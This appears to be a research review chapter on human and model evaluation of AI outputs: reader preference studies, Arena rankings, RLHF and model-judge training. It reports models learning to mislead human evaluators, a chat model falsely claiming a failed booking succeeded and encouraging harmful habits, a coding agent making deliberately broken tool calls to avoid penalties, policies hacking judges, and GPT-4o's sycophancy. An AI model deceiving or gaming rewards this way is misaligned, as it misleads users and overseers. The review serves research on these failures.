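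The paper reports odds ratios, which can make the preferences look larger than they are. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio is the odds of choosing it, p/(1 − p), divided by the odds of choosing the human passage, (1 − p)/p. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that readers chose the AI passage about 27 percent of the time. The table gives each odds ratio alongside the percentage of choices that went to the AI passage.

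| Readers | AI condition | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Instructions only | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General | Instructions only | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| MFA-trained | Fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Fine-tuned | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Fine-tuning reversed the MFA readers' preference and strengthened the general readers'. It also removed many of the habits that mark AI prose, such as a high density of clichés. An AI-text detector flagged 97 percent of the passages written from instructions alone, but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, MFA readers were much less likely to choose passages that the detector rated as more AI-like, while general readers were far less sensitive to the difference. The two conditions used different sets of models and authors, so fine-tuning may not explain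 the whole change.

General readers' judgements of style look more like a failure to see a difference. Readers had the author's own passage in front of them, and the MFA readers agreed moderately well about which imitation was closer, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. General readers scored 0.10 and split almost evenly between human and AI, as they would if most of them were guessing.

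It is harder to show that readers are wrong about writing quality, because there is no original to compare with. A general reader who prefers the AI passage has missed something if learning to spot the clichés would change their mind, but has made no mistake if it wouldn't. The experiment did not teach readers to spot clichés, so it does not show which was true of its readers.

Agreement among general readers about quality was only 0.08, which could come from guessing or from varied tastes. Asking each person to judge the same pair twice would help distinguish the two, since someone with a firm taste should choose the same passage again. The MFA readers agreed more, at 0.41, but that may only reflect a taste shared by people with similar training. They weren't rejecting AI prose on principle, though, since they preferred it once its usual mannerisms were gone.

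General readers have also preferred AI prose outside this experiment. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI ones. AI prose may already be good enough for a publisher who only wants to please such readers, but one who wants a faithful imitation of an author would do better to ask the MFA readers.

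### Near and deep expertise

Knowing a field may not be enough to judge an answer about a narrow topic within it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) studied experts who judged long AI-written computer science reports that cited the literature. In the near-expert condition, four annotators judged reports on questions in or close to their field. In the deep-expert condition, five annotators wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately, often from their own research, and judged the resulting reports.

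Hwang and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of a model judge. The model agreed with near-experts on 39 of 60 pairs (65.0 percent) and with deep experts on 43 of 75 (57.3 percent). They conclude that the model judges more like a near-expert, but with so few pairs, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The questions and one of the systems that wrote the reports also differed between the conditions.

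In a follow-up, the annotators went back to passages where they and the model had disagreed about relevance, and read the model's reasons. Near-experts and deep experts insisted on their own answer about equally often. When they did not, near-experts were more likely to adopt the model's answer, while deep experts tended to call the disagreement subjective. A user who knows a field only roughly may therefore be easier to persuade with a plausible explanation than a deep expert.

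Even experts do not share one standard. In an earlier part of the study, where the researchers assigned questions at random, two experts gave the same verdict on only 55 percent of pairs. The figure is low partly because a pair counted as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other did not. But the experts also cared about different things. One expert's preferences mostly followed whether a report was relevant and complete, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. A developer who replaces lay judges with experts still has to choose which experts' standard to use.

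### Public preference rankings

Arena, a website that began as Chatbot Arena at the University of California, Berkeley and was later called LMArena, collects such judgements. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena says it has collected more than five million votes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, describes the site's users as a large community of model enthusiasts. They choose to take part, so they may not resemble typical users or experts.

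The site turns votes into scores similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. On the standard Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their direct comparisons. In the week to November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general text ranking with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1,503, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary. A lead of 24 points means that voters would prefer the first model to the seventh only about 53 percent of the time. Two points separated the models from seventh to tenth place, which is practically a coin toss.

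Claude Fable 5.2 also had the same score as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company. The two may be equally good at what visitors ask of them, or one may be better in ways that visitors can't see. More votes would not show which is true. In September, IT之家 listed a leading model with 27,189 votes and a margin of error of five points either way, which covers chance variation in the votes but not a mistake that most voters share.

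Arena's operators have tried to remove some surface cues. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, introduced *style control*, which adjusts for an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. In simplified form, the method assumes that

log(P / (1 − P)) = a − b + w × (style of A − style of B),

where P is the chance that model A's answer wins and a and b are the two models' ratings. The weight w measures how much a stylistic feature sways voters, and the method estimates it from the votes along with the ratings. The adjusted ratings then show how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. For hard prompts, the adjustment put Claude 3.5 Sonnet level with ChatGPT-4o in first place and lifted Llama-3.1-405B to third.

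Style control corrects only for the features it counts. Arena later introduced a separate control for emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. None of these adjustments would reveal an invented summit. They can also remove credit for real quality, since an answer may be longer because it includes a warning the user needed.

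Arena now has a separate ranking for difficult prompts from expert users, which Arena's *Studying the Frontier* recommends for telling the leading models apart. The person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, so a model's position there could change for two reasons: harder questions may expose weaknesses that easy ones do not, and experts may notice faults that other voters miss. Having experts and other people vote on the same answers would separate the two effects. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, which drew on Arena's data, Gostev (2026) named satisfying expert users as one of the important gaps left in models' abilities.

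For agents, which carry out tasks and answer questions, Arena also uses signals that do not depend on anyone's impression of the result. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes one that measures how reliably a model uses the command line, where it types instructions to a computer.

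## What happens when human approval becomes the training signal

When a developer trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, each mistaken approval teaches the model to produce similar answers. Approving a bad answer can therefore lead to many more, not just the one a user would get by accepting it in ordinary use.

RLHF collects people's ratings, trains a reward model on them, and uses that model to train the policy, so the policy never learns directly from true quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes what can go wrong at each step.

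### Errors along the chain

Ratings can be wrong because raters rush, and raters paid per example earn more by rushing. Raters may also see too little to judge correctly. Casper and colleagues describe a project that trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it, because the raters could not tell the difference.

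The form of the rating can also lose information. Casper and colleagues imagine a rater comparing action A, which is worth 1, with action B, which is worth 10. The rater always values A correctly, but recognises B's value only 40 percent of the time and otherwise thinks B is worthless. If the rater only says which action is better, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, even though the rater's estimates of B's value average 4.

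A reward model can be wrong even when every rating is correct, because many different scoring rules fit the same ratings. In practice, the ratings also conflict. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which annotators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63 and 77 percent of the time. A single reward model fitted to conflicting ratings usually reflects the majority's view.

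Reward models also go out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that Meta built for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on data through September 2024 picked the reply that annotators preferred in 72.5 percent of that month's comparisons, but in only 57.2 percent of the October batch, where random guessing would be right half the time. Adding the October data to its training raised its accuracy on that batch to 72.1 percent.

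The last step makes these errors worse, because training moves the policy towards unfamiliar outputs, where the reward model is least reliable. This is one source of the overoptimisation curves described earlier. Developers may not notice, since they often check the finished policy by asking people to rate it again, and raters will probably miss any fault they missed during training.

Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if solving it would take a different method. They classify careless mistakes as tractable and two other problems as fundamental: people cannot judge difficult work well, even with full information and plenty of time, and models can mislead them.

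### How a small bias grows

Random mistakes in ratings largely average out during training, but a bias that raters share can grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In their model, training changes the probability of each answer y from P₀(y) to

P(y) = P₀(y) × e^(k·r(y)) / Z,

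where r(y) is the reward for the answer, k is how hard training pushes towards reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training on human approval can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit in the model. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 60 percent of the time. A standard reward model then learns to score agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5ᵏ, where k is larger when training puts more weight on reward and less on staying close to the original model. A model that agreed with false beliefs 20 percent of the time before training will agree 27 percent of the time when k is 1, 65 percent when k is 5 and 94 percent when k is 10.

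The effect also depends on the starting model. If a model never agrees with false beliefs, training has no such agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often scored agreeing with a false belief above correcting it, and that the difference in scores predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

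### A test with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of whether this kind of training makes a model better at fooling real people. In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem.

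For the reading task, the researchers trained two policies. One was trained against a task-specific reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they first watched how people check code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest of its official tests, which averaged 34 per program.

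Thirty-five evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

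| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely made the outputs more correct. Evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise reflects more convincing wrong answers rather than harder questions. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing.

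The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not simply trying less hard. But the trained model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so they had to rely on their tests. One evaluator wrote four tests and was certain the program was correct when it passed them all, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests. In the reading task, the trained models contradicted themselves less often and invented more believable evidence.

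Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models did become more correct, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate increased much less. The flawed reward probably caused the effect, since the same training method worked when the reward was accurate.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the reading experiment and found serious problems in its code. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

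The policy also received little of the story, because the code cut the text off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and by its ratings the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88 percent of the questions. When they repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time. A policy that cannot find the right answer can still earn more reward by arguing more persuasively for a guess.

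They then reran the version with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original experiment.

To find out how much the missing text mattered, they kept the newer model but shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The text clearly mattered a great deal, but this run withheld text from both the judge and the policy, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the judge. One hint comes from Wen and colleagues' run on true correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still improve when its reward was accurate.

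The rerun also doesn't fully support Chandna and colleagues' own explanation. They define reward hacking as reward rising while accuracy falls, and they attribute all of it in the original to the missing text. But that pattern did not return when they removed the text again, so the newer model or the added reasoning must have helped prevent it. Their definition is also narrow. It excludes a policy that earns more reward while its accuracy stays flat, although that would be a clear case of the evaluator's limits capping quality.

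According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators have limited information too. The first author added that judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper never mentions the limits on information. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but a reader could easily miss what that implies.

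The reply is reasonable for a company whose annotators can't read everything they rate. It fits this experiment less well, because the human evaluators had the passage but the reward models used in their place did not.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They found that the code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense programs that people find hard to read. They did not test whether fixing this would change the result. They also do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

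The human results show that a policy trained against a badly informed judge can learn to fool better-informed people, at least when those people have only a few minutes. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer who noticed that the judge didn't have the story would normally provide it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that approval and misleading language rose together after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating increased by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent of all answers. On a benchmark called Marketplace, the trained model produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

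### Annotators and ordinary users

Chandna and colleagues stress that standard RLHF uses paid annotators, whose feedback differs from that of ordinary users. A developer can train annotators, give them guidelines and more time, and ask several of them to rate the same output. Users choose what to rate and when, and most never rate anything.

Users do have the important advantage of knowing what they wanted. Han, Chen and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that expert annotators may have different priorities from the people who use the product. User feedback is also free and plentiful.

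*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons why training on user feedback is risky. Users may reward a model for confirming what they already believe, or for advice that feels good now but does harm later. They may also not see what the model did. Annotators share some of these weaknesses, but they usually have less personal stake in the answer.

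Williams and colleagues trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

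In another setting, users asked for support with harmful habits such as drug use. Some were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the model for encouraging these habits. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour would hardly affect an average over all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it.

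The researchers designed the gameable users to sound gullible or dependent, which made them easy to recognise. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn in training when such users exist and can be identified, but not how common they are among real users.

### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

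The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The company also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Its early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably added to the increase in sycophancy.

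OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before launch. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well.

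The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some models early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good.

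In this real product, user approval diverged from the company's own standard. We can't tell how much of the change came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a test of each. The trial users may also have been right about what they liked. People may like a flattering answer during a single conversation but reject it after thinking about it, so the length of the trial matters.

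### Training on users' reactions

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI assistant would react to a message with a heart, which users did for about 0.1 percent of messages. They then trained three versions of a chat model that differed only in how much weight this reward received, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
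|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase is small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, fitted to annotators' comparisons. If the scores are on that model's original scale, a drop of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time.

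Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model trained most heavily on hearts learned to end conversations early. When one user typed gibberish several times, it kept saying goodbye. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to help only with tone and style. Giving hearts more weight could make the assistant warmer, but it provided almost no training signal for accuracy.

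Hearts did correlate with users coming back. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of messages a user gave hearts to on the first day went with 8 percent higher odds of using the assistant a week or two later. But this correlation comes from people who gave hearts freely, and it may not hold for hearts that a model has learned to attract.

Nie and colleagues saw this kind of divergence between reward and goal in their social chat models. Their goal was engagement, which differs from true quality but could be measured separately from the reward. On users' conversations, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, above the usual range of 50 to 65 percent. But in a week-long trial with real users, engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. The team had a warning before launch, when the new version scored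 higher only 43.7 percent of the time on conversations from internal testing. They now treat any figure above 65 percent as a sign of trouble.

Annotators' preferences were the main reward for these models. The team also tried to predict users' reactions but decided not to use the predictions directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Users tended not to give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but to give one to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to write long answers instead of asking what the user meant. Users also gave many thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so training on them would reward flattery. The team still used some of the predictions to help choose which replies to include in training data.

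A signal based on what users do with the work may be harder to exploit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' responses, producing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

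The agent still found loopholes. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so the agent learned to avoid bad scores by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor also scored edits, so the agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky ones, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. This second bias is the opposite of the one Nie and colleagues found with thumbs ratings. Cursor noticed both problems and corrected the reward.

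Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are harder to get away with in live use, because people trying to get work done will complain when the agent stops being useful. This is good reason to expect live feedback to expose refusals, broken edits and needless questions, but less reason to expect it to expose a silent bug. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so if the shop owner's stock program loses its first sale a month later, the edit will already have counted as a success.

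*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several time periods, instead of a single reaction, to make user signals more informative. A developer can then see which behaviour a policy is exploiting and penalise it separately. Longer periods also give users more time to discover a fault, but a fault they never trace to the model will still not affect its reward.

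## What a model learns from a model judge

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often have a model do the rating instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook since updated, puts the 2026 price of a human rating at a dollar or more and the price of a strong model's rating at less than a cent. The difference was smaller in 2023, when *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimated that a human rating cost 67 cents and a model's cost 6 cents.

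Model judges also let developers use reinforcement learning where no program can check the answer. For each prompt, a person or a model writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and the judge checks the answer against each criterion. If a museum curator asks for five obscure artefacts, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports, including ones from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, as signs that rubric-based rewards are useful in large-scale training.

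A model judge may know more than the annotator it replaces, which raises the cap wherever the annotator lacked knowledge. But the policy is then trained on the judge's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) says that the reward inherits the blind spots of the model that gives it. The textbook's rule of thumb is that model ratings have low noise and high bias, the reverse of human ratings. Replacing human ratings with model ratings is a poor trade for training, which tolerates noise better than bias.

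### Training against judges of different skill

A judge's blind spots are easiest to study on tasks with known answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 5,473 school maths problems. Wang gave a model judge each problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the final answer was right. The reward rose with the probability the judge assigned to "yes". Wang used eight judges in 12 combinations with the policies, and tested the policies on 200 other problems. The table shows some of the results after 150 training steps.

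| Source of reward | Policy | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 judge, 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| True answers | 0.5B | – | 33% → 32% |
| True answers | 1.5B | – | 61% → 65% |

With the 3B judge, approval of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57 to 91 percent while their accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points in any of the 12 combinations.

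The last two rows show a control in which Wang used the same training method but rewarded correct answers. On a larger test of 500 problems, this raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may have had nothing to do with its earlier failure to improve. The 3B judge probably did contribute to its decline, since the policy did not decline when the reward was accurate.

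Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. The policies had not found a word that made the judges say yes regardless of the solution. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge, the most skilled of the eight, accepted this answer. Wang's judges answered in one word without working anything out, and a judge that redid the sum might have caught the error.

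In 11 of the 12 combinations, the policy's sampled answers became more accurate during training, so a developer could easily have thought the training was working. Wang checked four of these and found that the policy was mostly just giving its most likely answer more consistently. For example, when the 0.5B policy trained against the 3B judge, the accuracy of its random samples rose by 13 points in the first 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most likely answers rose by only 0.4 points.

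### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Wang mainly asked what determines how far such hacking goes. If it depends on the gap in skill between judge and policy, developers could keep training stronger policies as long as the judge stayed well ahead. But if it depends on the judge's own skill, a judge that made many mistakes would be unsafe even if it were far ahead of the policy.

Wang measured skill by the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. This number, called the AUC, is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The gap compares it with the policy's accuracy a before training:

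gap = log(AUC / (1 − AUC)) − log(a / (1 − a)).

The depth of hacking is

(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training and F is the rate late in training. A depth of 0 means that training produced no new false positives, and a depth of 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer. For the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge, the false-positive rate rose from 27 to 86 percent, a depth of about 0.8.

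That pair had a larger gap than the 1.5B policy and the 7B judge (2.40 against 1.49), but the 3B judge resisted hacking less well. Hacking reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and 90 steps with the 7B judge, and it levelled off at about 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The 7B judge was more skilled, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.84, so this comparison suggests that a judge's skill explains its resistance to hacking better than the gap does.

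Across all 12 combinations, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with the gap. Only the correlation with skill was clearly different from zero. But the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00, so 12 combinations were too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically. They are also harder to distinguish because the gap is calculated from the judge's skill and the combinations share judges and policies.

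A judge's size only roughly predicts its skill. Within each model family, the larger judge was hacked less deeply. But three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, ended at hacking depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the same policy.

Wang's results provide little evidence about judges much weaker than the policy, which developers will have to rely on if policies outgrow their judges. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the policy did. Wang cites a debate experiment in which weakening a judge that was already weaker than the policy sped up hacking, but this both lowered the judge's skill and widened the gap between the two, so either could be the cause. Wang's policies and judges were also tiny by current standards, so the size of the declines may not carry over to leading models.

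### Blind spots that judges share

On open-ended tasks, it is only partly true that better judges produce better policies. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using rubrics and a range of model judges. Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B, a cheap judge, scored on average within one point out of 100 of those trained with the best judge tried. Grading with Gemma cost about 99 percent less than grading with the frontier models that scored the finished policies.

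Agreement with those frontier models did not reliably predict which judge would train the best policy. GPT OSS 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but on one set of medical questions the policy trained with it scored 37, while the one trained with Grok scored 46. Still, one very poor judge left the smallest policy well below its starting score.

These results are good evidence that developers can often save money on judges. They are weaker evidence about true quality, because the final scores came from three frontier models rather than known answers. If the training judge and the scoring models all missed the same fault, the policy would get credit for work that contained it.

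Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows that judges from different developers can share such blind spots. A policy with 4 billion parameters answered school maths problems and judged its own answers. Zhou kept its accuracy low by not letting it reason before answering. Training raised the share of answers it accepted from 72 to 94 percent, while only about 20 percent were correct. False-positive rates also rose for judges that had played no part in the training, from 48 to 57 percent for a Llama judge and from 76 to 92 percent for a Gemma judge.

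After training, a panel that required the policy's own judge and these two to agree still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have accepted about 47 percent, the product of their separate rates. Shared errors therefore made the panel worse, but it failed mostly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own.

When Zhou used the panel's unanimous verdict as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges, and the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41 to 73 percent. The false-positive rate of a larger judge outside the panel also rose, from 56 to 85 percent.

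A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's accuracy by no more than the policy's error rate. When Zhou let the policy reason first, it answered 84 percent of a different set of problems correctly before training, and after training the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the policy mostly fails.

Zhou addresses this by making the judge write down its own answer before it uses the policy's. Telling the judge to recompute the answer left its false-positive rate at 72 percent, while making it commit to an answer first cut the rate to 1.2 percent. A judge that works independently and accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems.

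Committing to its own solution first lets a judge use the skill it has, but doesn't improve that skill. On programming tasks, this made a judge with 8 billion parameters more reliable and one with 1.7 billion less reliable, because the smaller judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. Using the method as a reward also requires a final answer that can be matched exactly, which essays and legal advice don't have.

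### What carries over to new questions

A judge can also hold a policy back by rejecting good work. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied both kinds of error in 814 training runs. Two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had a higher expected reward only if the judge would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run trained the policy on 750 questions and then tested it on about 750 new ones.

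The judges' verdicts on single answers hardly affected the policy's answers to new questions. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer to a training question, the policy memorised that answer. On training questions, judges accepted wrong answers from their own policies 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

Correct verdicts did not carry over much better. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with the untrained one following a simple rule. The untrained policy sampled 32 answers to each question and said "I don't know" on the questions where those answers agreed least, exactly as often as the trained policy did. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with "I don't know" worth 50. Policies trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far stronger judge, scored 0.3 above it, and those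 trained with a judge that could read the reference answers scored 1.0 above it. These graders' knowledge added only about one correct answer per hundred new questions.

This makes sense because the policies must answer new questions without the judge. Training mostly taught them to do in one attempt what the untrained model could do by comparing 32 attempts. So the policy's own knowledge limited improvement in recalling facts more than the judge's knowledge did.

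General patterns in the judge's verdicts carried over to new questions. Yue and Vance built a grader to reward long answers, and models trained with it gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A judge's pattern of rejecting correct answers to one kind of question also carried over.

### Twelve capitals

The judges were too lenient at their normal setting. The Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, so the policies trained with it learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the score an answer needed to pass. For the strictest setting, they raised it until each judge accepted only 35 percent of answers.

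Lazear's advice to a firm with noisy information was also to raise the bar, but this has a cost. If a share p of answers is correct and the judge accepts a share A, with A smaller than p, it must reject at least

1 − A/p

of the correct answers, however skilled it is. On one set of questions, about 83 percent of Llama's answers were correct, so a judge that accepted 35 percent had to reject at least 58 percent of the correct ones. The judge's blind spots determined which ones it rejected.

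Of the 750 training questions in that set, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96 percent probability of being correct, and an answer needed more than 98 percent to pass.

After training, Llama answered "I don't know" to 98 percent of the questions about 187 other former-state capitals that it could answer before training. It had named Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 samples before training, but afterward it declined to answer. It still answered nearly every question about the capital of a present-day country. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94 percent of the questions it had declined, so training had not erased the answers.

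To test whether the 12 verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. The table shows how many capitals of former states each policy then declined to give, out of those it had known but not seen in training.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama declined | Qwen declined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
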